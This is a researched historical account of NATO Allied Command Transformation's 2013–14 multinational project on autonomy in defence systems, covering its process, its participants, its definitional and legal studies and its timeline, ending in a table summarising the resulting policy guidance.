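# The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's 2013–14 project on autonomous systems: participants and process

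## What the campaign was and how it ran its projects

In 2013 and 2014, a group of European nations, the United States and NATO studied what increasing autonomy in machines would mean for armed forces. NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future capabilities, led the project, titled "Role of Autonomous Systems in Gaining Operational Access". It included several workshops and five studies, on definitions, law, ethics and human factors, military operations, and technology. On 29 October 2014, the participants published their findings in "Policy Guidance: Autonomy in Defence Systems", a booklet of about 30 pages for senior officials.

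The project was part of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), in which the US Joint Staff brings nations and international organisations together to work on shared military problems in two-year cycles. *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, the policy guidance bearing the names of two ACT staff members (Kuptel and Williams, 2014), calls the project a "focus area", the campaign's term at the time for a project.

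The campaign aims to find "non-materiel" solutions to gaps in what coalitions can do, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC)* (2023). In practice, these are concepts, procedures, handbooks and training rather than equipment. Members of the autonomous systems project could therefore expect it to produce advice and a shared vocabulary.

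### From experiments to products

The campaign grew out of the Multinational Experiment series, begun by US Joint Forces Command, which was then in charge of modernising how the American services fight together. Colom Piella (2013), who worked on the fifth experiment for the Spanish defence staff, recounts the series' history in *Experimentación militar y crisis complejas*. In the first experiment, in late 2001, Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States tried out ways for an improvised coalition to plan faster, using a new kind of standing headquarters. Canada and NATO joined for the second experiment in 2003, France for the third in 2004, and Finland and Sweden for the fourth in 2006.

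The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and had about 800 participants from eight nations and NATO, according to Route Fifty's *Multinational force tests collaboration* (2006). Colom Piella writes that the organisers of the fifth invented a crisis in which bird flu breaks out in sub-Saharan Africa amid border disputes and the beginnings of an insurgency. Military and civilian planners used it to test their draft procedures for working together. Spain sent people from its foreign ministry and aid agency, as well as university professors and think-tank researchers. The later campaign continued to bring in outsiders.

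Lawlor reported in *International Doctrine Development Thrives* that work on the vast majority of the sixth experiment's objectives consisted of developing concepts and doctrine, although one logistics solution was already in use in Afghanistan. The seventh and last experiment, "Access to the Global Commons", took two years and involved 18 nations and organisations, according to the Hoover Institution's *Multinational Experiment 7 (MNE 7) Product Catalogue* (2013).

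By then the series had lost its original sponsor, because the United States had dissolved Joint Forces Command in 2011. J7, the Joint Staff directorate responsible for developing the joint force, set up the new campaign in 2013. Robinson (2018), in *Born Multinational*, explains the reasoning from the Joint Staff's side. The old series had concentrated on developing concepts and especially on testing them by experiment. J7 wanted projects to deliver things that forces could use, and it let each team choose its method. Some teams kept to experiments, while others borrowed from systems engineering or from business techniques for removing waste and error.

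A budget cut may also have pushed the campaign away from experiments. The Joint Staff's budget paper *Joint Experimentation* (April 2013) records that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the American joint experimentation programme to be turned into an assessment programme. The request for fiscal year 2014 fell from a planned $21.7 million to $12.7 million. The paper does not mention the multinational campaign, so it cannot establish that the cut affected the campaign, but the same directorate was moving away from experiments both at home and with its partners that year.

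Robinson was promoting a programme he worked for, and most of the successes he lists are frameworks, planning guides and studies, so "usable" should be read with care. Still, the change was real for the autonomous systems project. Kuptel and Williams describe studies, workshops and seminars that led to written recommendations, and they mention no experiment.

### How a problem became a project

The fullest accounts of how the campaign worked are Robinson's article and the Multinational Capability Development Campaign's undated overview, *Closing the Gaps in Multinational Operation*, which cites terms of reference from January 2017. Both date from about 2018, so some details may not apply to 2013. Robinson mentions significant improvements to the proposal process, quality control and internal documentation by the start of the 2017–18 cycle.

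According to these accounts, a cycle began when members proposed problems they thought others shared. They then narrowed the list through formal procedure and informal talks. The basic test was whether a proposer could recruit other members into a team to do the work. Proposals that attracted enough interest and resources entered the programme for that cycle.

Belonging to the campaign did not commit a nation to any particular project. Only some members joined the autonomous systems project, and the selection method did not oblige the rest to take a position on autonomy.

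Each contributing member could also invite experts from its own country's public bodies, companies and universities, or from specialist military centres, a practice the Joint Staff calls "reachback". It was in use in 2013–14. COE CSW's *Combined Operations from the Sea Through the Littorals* records, for example, that this NATO-affiliated centre for operations in confined and shallow waters co-led another of the campaign's projects for nearly two years at ACT's request.

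The cycle lasted 24 months:

- 6 months to analyse requirements and plan
- 16 months to carry out the work and write the products
- 2 months for approval

If the first cycle followed this pattern from January 2013, production ran from July 2013 to the end of October 2014, and approval took up November and December. This is an inference from the later schedule, but a fairly safe one, because the few firm dates fit. The cyber project held its first workshop in October 2013, the policy guidance on autonomy is dated two days before production would have ended, and COE CSW sent out its finished study in November 2014, after the steering group had accepted it.

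### Who was in charge, and who could join

The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's overview describes three layers of management. The Executive Steering Group set the programme's direction. Each member nation or organisation appointed a senior representative to it, typically a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar standing, and J7 chose the chair. Below it, the National Directors handled daily business for their own nation or organisation, including assigning people and money to projects. The head of J7's campaign branch chaired their meetings. A Secretariat staffed by the United States tracked the projects and answered enquiries.

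The United States held both chairs and ran the office, but other members could lead the projects. ACT led the project on autonomous systems, and Italy and Norway co-chaired the first cyber workshop.

A nation or international organisation that wanted to join wrote to the chair of the Executive Steering Group, who circulated the application under a silence procedure. The applicant was admitted if no existing member objected within the time allowed, usually 30 days. Robinson and the overview give the same account of this process and of the two kinds of status an applicant could request.

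Contributors supplied expertise, facilities, equipment or money. They formed the core group that planned and carried out the work, and had full access to all activities and products. Observers followed the work without committing resources and did not receive the same benefits.

In the first cycle, a member's status could differ between focus areas. The European Defence Agency's *MCDC Campaign 2013-2014* (2013) lists the agency, an EU body that helps governments develop military capabilities together, as a contributor to two focus areas and an observer in three others, including autonomous systems. The later overview instead describes status as something a member held across the whole campaign.

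The campaign concentrated on principle on ad hoc coalitions rather than standing alliances, so countries outside NATO, such as Austria and Switzerland, could work alongside ACT on equal terms in the autonomous systems project. It also aimed to keep its work unclassified, which made it easier for members with different security arrangements to share results.

The campaign's products were not binding. Kuptel and Williams state that the policy guidance does not necessarily reflect the official views of any nation or organisation, and that members should treat it as a recommendation.

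### The theme for 2013–14

All the focus areas in the first cycle shared the theme Combined Operational Access. In military usage, "combined" means involving forces of more than one nation. Operational access is the ability to bring forces into an area with enough freedom of action to carry out their mission. The European Defence Agency presented the theme as the next step after the last Multinational Experiment, which had dealt with access to the "global commons", the spaces that no state owns, such as the high seas.

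The theme also matched an American priority. For fiscal year 2014, the Joint Staff planned to emphasise its Joint Operational Access Concept, including operations where an opponent tries to keep forces out or restrict what they can do once they arrive.

Besides autonomous systems, the European Defence Agency listed four focus areas that it had joined:

- "Cyber Implications of Combined Operational Access"
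- "Strategic Communication in Combined Operational Access"
- "Combined Operational Fires", on the joint use of weapons such as artillery and missiles
- "Maritime Approach to Combined Operational Access in the Littoral", on operations along coasts

The full programme was larger. COE CSW counts seven focus areas, including its own coastal study, which appears to be the maritime project under a later title. A sixth project was the campaign's *Understand to Prevent* (2014), in which a team from seven nations argued that armed forces should do more to prevent conflicts from turning violent. Its subject has little to do with getting forces into a defended area, which suggests the members applied the theme loosely.

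The case for including autonomy was stronger. An uncrewed vehicle can enter a dangerous area without risking a crew, but if an operator steers it by radio, the defender can jam the link. Autonomous functioning, the term Kuptel and Williams prefer for a machine completing a task without human intervention, reduces dependence on that link. They write that it allows unmanned vehicles to navigate, monitor their surroundings and diagnose faults without regular control communications, and that a system able to cope with losing a data link is more likely to survive and finish its mission. However, they add that such a system may come to rely more on other links, such as those to sensors elsewhere.

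The same property makes autonomous systems harder to stop. Kuptel and Williams point out that forces facing them could no longer rely on jamming, and the project's problem statement therefore covered defence against autonomous systems as well as their development and use. Apart from these points, the guidance mentions access only in passing. It treats autonomy as a general question for defence ministries and covers air, land and sea, but not space or cyber operations.

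Kuptel and Williams put the campaign's membership in 2013–14 at 19 nations, NATO and the European Union, a total of 21. *Understand to Prevent*, dated only a month later, counts 23 nations and organisations. Observers may have been counted differently, or new members may have joined during the cycle.

The campaign's membership kept changing, so later lists do not establish who belonged in 2013. *Military Contribution to the Prevention of Violent Conflict* (Boehlke and Canfor-Dumas, 2017) lists 21 nations, the European Defence Agency and ACT, with Japan as an observer. The campaign's overview from about a year later includes Australia and Japan among the members and no longer includes Turkey.

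### The policy setting in 2014

Few governments had a policy on military autonomy when the project finished. Most handled it, if at all, through their ordinary legal review and procurement procedures. Kuptel and Williams describe the United States as the leader in publicly available policy because of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", of November 2012. By their account, the directive covers crewed and uncrewed platforms and guided munitions, but not mines, cyber weapons or munitions that a person guides by hand. Its guidelines are meant to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

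The International Committee of the Red Cross described the directive in more detail after its own expert meeting in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014, attended by 21 states and 13 independent experts (ICRC, 2014). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. A supervised system, such as a defence against incoming missiles, falls between the two because it selects its own targets while a human watches and can stop it.

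The ICRC counted two states with public national policies. One was the United Kingdom, whose policy was that weapons would always operate under human control. Kuptel and Williams do not mention this policy in their survey, which is odd because the United Kingdom contributed to the project.

Kuptel and Williams list the international meetings. Experts discussed policy and governance at Chatham House, the London think tank, in February 2014, a month before the Red Cross meeting. In May the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, held their first meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Kuptel and Williams put the number of parties at 117 and attribute the initiative partly to pressure from campaigners, including the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Human Rights Watch.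 The parties agreed to take up the subject again at a formal session in November 2014, only weeks after the policy guidance came out.

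## Who took part: nations, organisations and individuals

Ten nations, ACT and the European Union had a formal role in the autonomous systems project. Kuptel and Williams list them at the front of the policy guidance:

- Project lead: NATO Allied Command Transformation
- Contributors: Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States
- Observers: Germany, the European Union, the Netherlands and Sweden

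Seven of the campaign's 19 nations were contributors, three were observers, and nine had no listed role. Some of those nine, such as Italy and Norway, worked on the cyber project instead.

Three of the seven contributors (Austria, Finland and Switzerland) were outside NATO at the time, as was Sweden, an observer. The project's problem statement accordingly refers to the needs of "coalitions" rather than those of the alliance. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

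The list is a poor guide to how much work each member did. Switzerland, the United States and the Czech Republic each led or co-led one of the five studies. Kuptel and Williams mention no particular task for Austria, Finland, Poland or the United Kingdom, although all four were contributors. They write that the Netherlands, which formally joined as an observer, "also made a substantial contribution". They don't explain what the Dutch contributed, or why the Netherlands kept a status meant for members that committed no resources.

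The "European Union" on the list probably means the European Defence Agency, which described itself as an observer in the project. A later list of the campaign's members names the agency instead of the Union.

### A participant missing from the list

At least one organisation not on the official list attended the project's meetings. This was NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence in Rome, which specialises in computer simulation for military training and planning. Centres of excellence work for NATO but are outside its command structure, and sponsoring nations fund and staff them. In 2014 the Czech Republic, Italy and the United States sponsored the Rome centre.

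The centre's director, Colonel Stefano Nicolò, describes its involvement in the front matter of Hodicky's *Modelling and Simulation for Autonomous Systems* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop the centre held in Rome on 5–6 May 2014. In early 2012, ACT invited all the centres of excellence to consider how they might help bring autonomous systems into military operations. The Rome centre joined the NATO research group "Robotics Underpinning Future NATO Operations", then took part in the focus area's meetings, which ACT led.

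Nicolò writes that the centre presented what it had learned from both groups at ITEC 2013, a conference in Rome. It also showed real and simulated robots working together on basic tasks, and this led to the idea for the 2014 workshop. He does not name the staff who went to the focus area's meetings or say what they did there.

His account shows that the official list does not include everyone who attended. It also connects Italy indirectly to the project, as a sponsor of the centre. Other organisations may have attended in the same way.

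### The staff of Allied Command Transformation

Only four named people certainly worked on the project: Artur Kuptel, Andrew Williams, Roberta Arnold and Mark Roorda. The first two worked for ACT.

Lieutenant Colonel Kuptel was ACT's National Director, a job that covered ACT's daily business across the whole campaign. His title therefore does not show how much of the work on autonomy he did himself. The guidance gives his rank and post, but not his nationality or branch of service.

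Much more is known about Williams, ACT's lead analyst for the campaign, mainly from *Autonomous Systems*, a book he edited with Scharre that ACT published in 2015, after the project had ended. According to his biography there, he headed a section in the Operational Analysis Branch at ACT's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and had previously been an analyst at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research organisation. He had a master's degree in physics from the University of Manchester and a doctorate in public policy from Old Dominion University, also in Norfolk.

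His earlier subjects included private security companies, cooperation between soldiers and civilians, and how to judge whether a military operation is working. His training was in analysis and policy rather than robotics or law. He also wrote the project's study of definitions and later turned it into a chapter of the book.

The guidance lists Kuptel and Williams as the people who "represent" its authors, but its preface attributes the writing to the contributing nations and organisations together. It would therefore be wrong to credit its conclusions to the two men alone, although theirs are the only names available for library catalogues and citations.

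### The lawyers

Kuptel and Williams write that an "internationally recognized panel" of experts carried out the project's legal review, but do not name its members. The 2015 book makes it possible to identify one member with certainty and another with some confidence.

Roberta Arnold, a Swiss lawyer, certainly took part. In her chapter of Williams and Scharre's book, she writes that the project set up a study group of lawyers "including the author", and thanks her colleagues in that group for comments on her drafts. Her chapter presents the group's results on state responsibility, the law on when a state must answer for breaching its international obligations.

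Arnold was a researcher at the Swiss Military Academy in Zurich from 2012 to 2015, and for part of that time she also worked as a lawyer in the Swiss attorney general's office. Earlier, she had advised the Swiss defence ministry on the laws of armed conflict and arms control. This background fits a legal study led by Switzerland. She notes that her views are not necessarily those of the ministry, so her participation is not evidence of an official Swiss position on autonomous weapons.

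The likely one is Nils Melzer. The book's chapter on targeting cites the project's legal study as "Melzer (ed.)", in a consolidated version of 6 August 2014, without a first name. Several things point to Nils Melzer, a Swiss specialist in the law of war:

- Williams's chapter cites a 2013 study by "N. Melzer" for the European Parliament on the human rights implications of drones and robots in warfare.
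- Melzer spent much of his career in Swiss institutions. Just Security's *Nils Melzer*, a profile of him, lists posts at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the University of Zurich and the Swiss foreign ministry.
- He had experience of this kind of panel. The same profile places him in the expert group that drafted the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, which a NATO-affiliated centre sponsored.

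Melzer worked for the Red Cross from 1999 to 2011, as a delegate in the field and as a legal adviser in Geneva, according to the ICRC's *Nils Melzer*. He was very likely the editor, though this is an inference. If so, the person in charge of the legal text had spent over a decade at the organisation most closely associated with the laws of war.

Mark Roorda, who wrote the chapter on targeting, is the only author whose biography in the book mentions the project. It describes him as "a participant" without further detail. Roorda joined the Royal Netherlands Marine Corps in 2004 and served in Afghanistan, where he directed air strikes and artillery fire and worked with unmanned systems. By 2015 he was writing a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Defence Academy on whether and when armed forces may legitimately use unmanned weapons against targets.

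Roorda could have contributed to the legal study, the military study or both. His involvement is also the clearest evidence of the Netherlands' "substantial contribution". Other people may have taken part too, possibly including Erik Theunissen, a professor at the same academy who works on navigation and unmanned aircraft. He co-wrote another chapter, but his biography does not mention the project.

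### Authors who may have taken part

General Jean-Paul Paloméros, the French air force officer who commanded ACT, writes in the foreword to Williams and Scharre's book that the project brought together scientific, policy, legal and military experts. He says the book expands on their contributions and includes "several new authors". He does not say which of the 19 authors were new, so a chapter in the book is weak evidence that its author had worked on the project.

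It is hardest to tell whether Chris Mayer took part. He was a lieutenant colonel in the US Army who taught philosophy at the military academy at West Point, and he wrote the book's chapter on ethics. The United States co-led the project's study of ethics and human factors, so he would have been an obvious person to invite, but neither his biography nor his chapter mentions that he took part.

His arguments, however, closely match the ethics section of the policy guidance. Both texts argue that a machine has no right to self-defence and cannot act as an agent of the state, which undercuts two of the usual justifications for killing in war. They also warn that an enemy who can destroy only machines may turn to killing civilians, and that soldiers who no longer fight in person may value courage less. Both use the example of a self-driving truck sent into a crowd.

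Mayer may have helped to write the ethics study, or he may have taken these points from the guidance, which he cites for its definition of autonomy. The first explanation is still a guess, but it seems more likely because so many of the arguments match and Paloméros describes the book as building on the participants' work.

For most of the other authors, nationality is the only sign of a possible link to the project. Pertti Saariluoma, a Finnish professor of cognitive science, sat on Finland's scientific advisory board for defence. Christoph Sulzbachner, Christian Zinner and Thomas Kadiofsky worked on machine vision at the Austrian Institute of Technology. Finland and Austria both contributed to the project, and contributors could call on experts from universities and research institutes, so any of these four might have been involved, though none of their biographies mentions it.

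By contrast, Benoit Arbour, Matthew MacLeod and Sean Bourdon, three scientists at Canada's defence research agency, were probably among the new authors. Canada is not on the project's list of members. MacLeod's biography describes his other work on unmanned systems in some detail, including a separate international group on autonomous systems that he joined in spring 2014, but does not mention the campaign.

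The acknowledgements are also inconclusive. Williams and Scharre thank the book's external reviewers and the "original members" of the focus area in a single list of 11 names: Alex Bourque, John Canning, Harry Drottz, Candace Eschelman-Haynes, Sylwester Filipczak, Candace Hetzer, Patrick Lin, Simon Purton, Jeffrey Thurnher (whose name the book misspells), Stefan Trnka and Larrel Walters. Some of them presumably belonged to the project team, but the editors do not say which. Thurnher, a military lawyer, commented on Roorda's chapter, which suggests that he was a reviewer, though he could also have been a member.

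### Paul Scharre

There is no evidence that Scharre, the best-known person connected with the book, worked on the project.

He served in the US Army's Rangers in Iraq and Afghanistan before joining the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's civilian policy staff, in 2008. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. He left in 2013, the year the project began, and by the time the book came out he was directing a programme on future warfare at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

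Kuptel and Williams do not name Scharre in the guidance. His biography in the book covers his government work and his talks at the United Nations, Chatham House and the NATO Defence College, but does not mention the project. That omission alone does not show that he took no part, because Arnold's biography also omits the project, and she was certainly part of it.

Arnold thanks "the other colleagues of the legal group" and separately thanks Scharre, whom she identifies by his think tank, which suggests that he was not in the legal group. Mayer thanks him for comments he made while reviewing the ethics chapter, including the point that weapons begin to resemble combatants as they take over more decisions. Both thank him for help with the book, which he was co-editing.

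Scharre's ideas overlap somewhat with the guidance, but the resemblance is too general to suggest that he helped draft it. His introductory chapter separates three questions that people tend to confuse when they discuss autonomy: how much control a human has over the machine, how sophisticated the machine's decisions are, and which task it performs. The guidance likewise advises policymakers to concentrate on the level of human control and the type of decision that a machine takes over. But Directive 3000.09 had already classified weapons by the human's role in selecting targets, and anyone working on the subject in 2014 would have known the directive.

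Scharre and the project's members did work in the same small field. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition of organisations seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, lists Scharre and Melzer among the speakers at the UN meeting of experts in May 2014. Scharre spoke on technical questions and Melzer on law. Since the United States contributed to the project, American officials may also have asked Scharre for advice before or after he left the Pentagon, but no source mentions it.

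His demonstrable influence on the guidance is indirect, through the directive that Kuptel and Williams describe in their survey of existing policy.

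## The five studies, the workshops and the timeline

The project team started from a problem statement, which Kuptel and Williams reproduce in the preface to the policy guidance. According to the statement, coalitions need to understand autonomous systems better, make their systems work together, and have guidance on developing, using and defending against them. The team then carried out five studies:

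| Study | Led by | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | ACT | What "autonomy" means |
| Law | Switzerland | Legal issues, mainly for weapons with autonomous capability |
| Human factors and ethics | United States and ACT | Future ethical, organisational and psychological effects |
| Military operations | ACT | Benefits and difficulties in operations |
| Technology | Czech Republic | Main technical developments and challenges |

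ACT led or co-led three of the five studies. The contributors without a named task may have written parts of several of them or only commented on drafts.

The studies cover the problem statement unevenly. All could improve understanding, but none dealt mainly with interoperability or with defence against autonomous systems. Kuptel and Williams list defence as a subject for further research and wargaming, which suggests the team had made little progress on it.

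Williams later described the definitional study in enough detail to show its reasoning, and Arnold outlined the legal one. Much less is known about how the team carried out the other three.

### How Williams studied definitions

In his chapter of Williams and Scharre's book, Williams explains that he gathered definitions from the literature, looked for common themes, and built a typology of the basic components of autonomy. He then tested his first findings at several expert workshops and revised them. Most of his material was public, though he also drew on discussions with experts.

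He does not say how many definitions he collected or how he chose them, so nobody could repeat the study exactly. But he prints dozens of them, from dictionaries, standards bodies, defence ministries and NASA, so readers can check much of his argument against them.

People were using "robot", "autonomous system" and "drone" loosely. Williams found four recent definitions of "robot" so close to those of "autonomous system" that he treated the terms as interchangeable. None of his official sources defined "drone", and NATO had deleted an earlier definition from its glossary.

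### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Williams describes an automatic process as one that follows fixed rules to turn a limited set of inputs into predictable outputs. People confuse automatic and autonomous processes because both run without human intervention, but an autonomous process makes choices in response to changes in its surroundings and will not always do the same thing with the same inputs.

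In a footnote, Williams considers the objection that an autonomous process might be no more than a very complicated automatic one if engineers know how likely each possible output is, though not which one will occur. He concedes that this could be true of programs that only optimise or sample at random, but doubts that anyone could build a useful system from such programs alone. He argues that a truly self-governing machine has to learn and adapt. Its overall behaviour could then be predictable even though its individual actions are not.

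This reply is hard to reconcile with the definition he later proposed, in which learning is only one of several behaviours a machine might show. A vehicle that works out its own route but never learns would meet that definition because it solves problems, but by the footnote's reasoning it might be merely automatic.

The line is also hard to draw in practice. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who uses the project's definition in another chapter of the book, counts a certain type of sea mine as autonomous because it releases a torpedo when a ship passes, but she excludes a landmine triggered by a tripwire. The sea mine may do no more than follow fixed rules, and Williams thought that most defence systems then called autonomous were really automatic.

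He writes that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to policy decisions about how much human control a machine needs, but it matters for understanding what autonomy is.

### Where a system ends

The word "system" caused a separate problem because, as Williams points out, it can refer to a microchip, an aircraft's flight controls, the whole aircraft, the aircraft with its ground station, or a country's entire air defences. Each of these contains the one before. In defence, people usually mean the complete capability, including the staff who operate it. A Predator drone has nobody on board, but the system as a whole is manned because it includes an operator and a large ground crew.

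If a system includes its operators, a "fully autonomous system" would have no human control in any part of it, but defence systems generally have some human control. A "higher level of autonomy" then means that control moves from one part of the system, such as the ground station, to another, such as the aircraft.

Williams's remedy was to state exactly where the system ends and which of its functions are autonomous. One of his examples is a reconnaissance aircraft designed to fly, select targets and process data autonomously. This description makes clear that only parts of the system are autonomous, and it applies whether or not the aircraft has a pilot. By contrast, "autonomous aircraft" could mean that the aircraft flies itself while people choose what it observes, or the reverse.

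### Why he did not adopt a scale

Defence officials and system designers had tried to measure autonomy in levels, partly to check whether their programmes were making progress. Williams reviews several of these scales.

The simplest are ladders, such as Thomas Sheridan's from 1992, which has ten steps, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In 2004 an industry group advising NATO used only four levels and placed nearly all the uncrewed aircraft of the day on the lowest two, as either remotely controlled or pre-programmed. Policymakers can grasp a ladder quickly, but its steps are not evenly spaced, and a single number does not show which function it describes.

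Engineers working for NASA instead rated each function separately on how the machine observes, interprets, decides and acts, with eight levels for each. This gives a fuller description, but it allows 4,096 combinations, and the result depends on how the engineer divides up the system's functions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the involvement of humans.

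In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up levels of autonomy. It found that a system could be at more than one level at once, and that the scales drew attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. The board wanted designers to state which tasks the human and the computer each perform. Williams arrived at similar advice from the study of definitions.

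### What the workshops changed

Williams brought a table of seven "dimensions" of autonomy to one of the project's workshops. According to the table, an autonomous agent has goals, senses itself and the world, interprets what it senses, reasons about it, chooses a course of action, evaluates the consequences, and adapts. The experts discussed the table at length but did not agree on how best to describe an autonomous system.

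Williams explains part of the difficulty by contrasting autonomy with mass or temperature, which an object has on its own. A machine is autonomous only in relation to something else, such as a task, an environment or a controller. The table also had a more practical flaw, because it described insects and robots equally well.

Computer scientists at the workshops suggested getting round this by saying that the behaviour comes from a computer program interacting with its surroundings. The discussions also made the definition less strict. Earlier versions had required a machine to show all the characteristics, but participants preferred a flexible list from which one was enough.

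Kuptel and Williams use the definition that came out of this work in the policy guidance. It requires a system, platform or software to finish a task without human intervention, through behaviour that results from "the interaction of computer programming with the external environment". Such behaviour may include reasoning, adapting to the unexpected, self-direction and learning. Design compromises, mission complexity, operating conditions, and law or policy determine which functions are autonomous and how far an operator can direct or cancel them.

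An automated function also needs no human intervention, so it meets the first condition, but its inputs, rules and outputs are fixed. The definition therefore relies mainly on "adaptation" to distinguish autonomous functions from automated ones, and Williams admits that the difference between adapting and learning needs further work.

The definition is deliberately of "autonomous functioning" rather than "autonomous system". Williams would have preferred to drop "autonomous system" altogether, because it implies that the whole machine is autonomous and distracts from the question of human control. He compared it to calling military vehicles "radio-enabled", which might have made sense when radios were new. He recommended "system with autonomous functions" instead, but accepted that the older term was too common to remove. Both the project and the book kept it in their titles.

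### The legal study

Arnold's chapter in Williams and Scharre's book lists the five questions that the legal group chose:

- whether weapons with autonomous functions are lawful in themselves
- whether forces may use them to select and attack targets in combat
- whether forces may use them for law enforcement and self-defence
- when a state is responsible for the harm they cause
- when an individual is criminally responsible for it

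The group decided to look beyond war, because armed forces also support the police and respond to disasters, and different rules apply to that work. It left out civilian uses and national laws on matters such as privacy and product liability. Kuptel and Williams say these laws vary too much between countries for a study of this kind.

Arnold's chapter gives a fair idea of how the lawyers worked, at least on state responsibility. She starts from the articles on the subject that the International Law Commission, a UN body, completed in 2001, and asks, for each relevant rule, whether autonomy creates a difficulty that an ordinary weapon would not.

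One of these rules excuses a state from an obligation that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes impossible to meet. A government might try to use this excuse after a software failure, but Arnold says it is not available to a state that was negligent or reckless, whatever weapon the state was using.

Arnold's answer on consent is less convincing. Some people argue that a state's consent to another state's attacks on its territory is undermined if it does not understand the autonomous system being used. She replies that the two governments would have to agree in advance on the limits of the mission and on who would be responsible if it failed. But a government that does not know how the system behaves may not know which limits to ask for.

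Her test also makes it easier to conclude that existing law is adequate, because she treats any problem that ordinary weapons also raise, such as victims' difficulty in getting compensation, as a general weakness of the law to be solved elsewhere. She accepts that users will find it harder to predict what systems do as they become more complex, and she advises states to take this into account when they test new ones.

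Apart from Arnold and the probable editor, Nils Melzer, the person most likely to have been on the panel is Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Thurnher, the American military lawyer thanked in the book. Reff (2015), in *USANATO Judge Advocate Talks Future Weapons at NATO Legal Conference*, reports a talk that Thurnher gave in Thessaloniki on 15 January 2015. The talk followed an ACT-led study of whether new weapons could comply with the law of armed conflict. Thurnher told Reff that taking part in "projects like these" helped to shape NATO doctrine, by which Thurnher may have meant the study, the conference or both.

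### The other three studies

For the remaining studies, Kuptel and Williams give the leads and a one-line description, but no authors or methods. The guidance contains a few clues, although its drafters may have rearranged the material.

The section on military operations tries to separate the benefits of autonomy from those of having no crew on board. It leaves out cost savings because there was too little rigorous analysis to support them. The ethics section sorts ethical issues into malfunction, misuse, unintended consequences and benefits. The guidance on technology describes autonomy as the product of several fields, including sensors, planning software, pattern recognition and control.

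All of this could have come from reading and expert discussion. There is no sign that the team surveyed soldiers or collected other new data.

### The workshops

Kuptel and Williams refer to "various workshops and seminars" but give no dates, places, programmes or lists of participants. The definitional study alone went to several workshops, but the total number of events is unknown.

NATO's modelling and simulation centre in Rome held its own workshop on 5–6 May 2014, which is easy to mistake for one of the project's. The Italian defence news site Difesa Online describes it as entirely the centre's own idea and work, with support from the Italian defence staff, and as open to the public and the press. It was much more technical than the project. According to Hodicky, the organisers received 50 papers, accepted 46 for presentation and published 32.

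The two were still connected through the centre's own part in the project and through Wayne Buck, an ACT employee who sat on the workshop's programme committee. Difesa Online's announcement also uses the phrase "systems with autonomous capabilities", meaning systems in which on-board software takes over some of the functions, and Kuptel and Williams use the same phrase throughout the guidance. People in Rome may therefore have adopted the project's preference for talking about functions by the spring of 2014, though the project could also have taken the phrase from them.

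### The proceedings report

Kuptel and Williams left citations out of the guidance for clarity. They say a separate proceedings report contains the references, the full studies and the workshop records, and that readers could request it from the campaign's secretariat by email. No public copy of the report is known, so outsiders cannot check most of the guidance against its sources.

Some of the underlying papers circulated. Williams cites his 2014 report, "Typological Analysis: Autonomous Systems", in his book with Scharre. Crootof cites two more documents from the same year, "Definitional Work for Autonomous Systems" and a "Consolidated Report" from the focus area.

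The "Consolidated Report" might be the proceedings report under another title, or the consolidated version of the legal study that Roorda cites. Crootof quotes a sentence from the "Consolidated Report" saying that almost any branch of international law may become relevant when a state hands a legal duty to a machine. Nearly the same sentence appears in the policy guidance, so the report must contain at least part of the legal study.

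### The timeline

These are the main dates up to publication, including outside events that bear on the project:

- **Early 2012:** ACT asks NATO's centres of excellence how they could help to bring autonomous systems into operations.
- **2013:** The campaign's cycle begins. The Rome centre attends project meetings and presents what it has learned at the ITEC conference.
- **26–28 March 2014:** The Red Cross holds its expert meeting in Geneva.
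- **5–6 May 2014:** The Rome centre holds its own workshop.
- **13–16 May 2014:** Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, in what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots calls the first multilateral meeting on the subject.
- **6 August 2014:** The legal group has a consolidated version of its study.
- **29 October 2014:** The participants publish the policy guidance.

Only the last two are exact dates from the project itself. ACT sent the 2012 invitation before the campaign existed, so it shows that ACT was already interested in the subject, not that the project had begun.

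January 2013 as the starting month remains an inference from the campaign's later schedule.

Reff describes the ACT-led work as an 18-month study, which gives a partial check on the timeline. He does not name the campaign, but the leader, subject and period all fit. Counting back 18 months from publication gives a start date at the end of April 2013. If he included the two months for approval at the end of 2014, the study began in July 2013, when production was due to start. Either date would mean that the first months of 2013 went mostly on planning.

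Arnold dates the project to 2013–15, which probably includes work on the book.

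## How the findings became the policy guidance, and how it was used

The policy guidance has six chapters of recommendations and a short conclusion. Five of the chapters draw on the project's studies, and the drafters added a sixth on public awareness:

| Chapter | Approximate length | Study behind it | Main advice to policymakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | 2 pages | Definitions | Use the word "autonomous" with great caution and concentrate on human control |
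| Military operations | 4 pages | Military operations | Weigh every claimed benefit against its risks |
| Law | 4 pages | Law | Review the legality of new systems and agree with other states on their lawful use |
| Ethics | 5 pages | Human factors and ethics | Debate the ethical questions openly and define who is responsible for what |
| Human factors | 2 pages | Human factors and ethics | Train people in new skills and agree on a way to describe human control |
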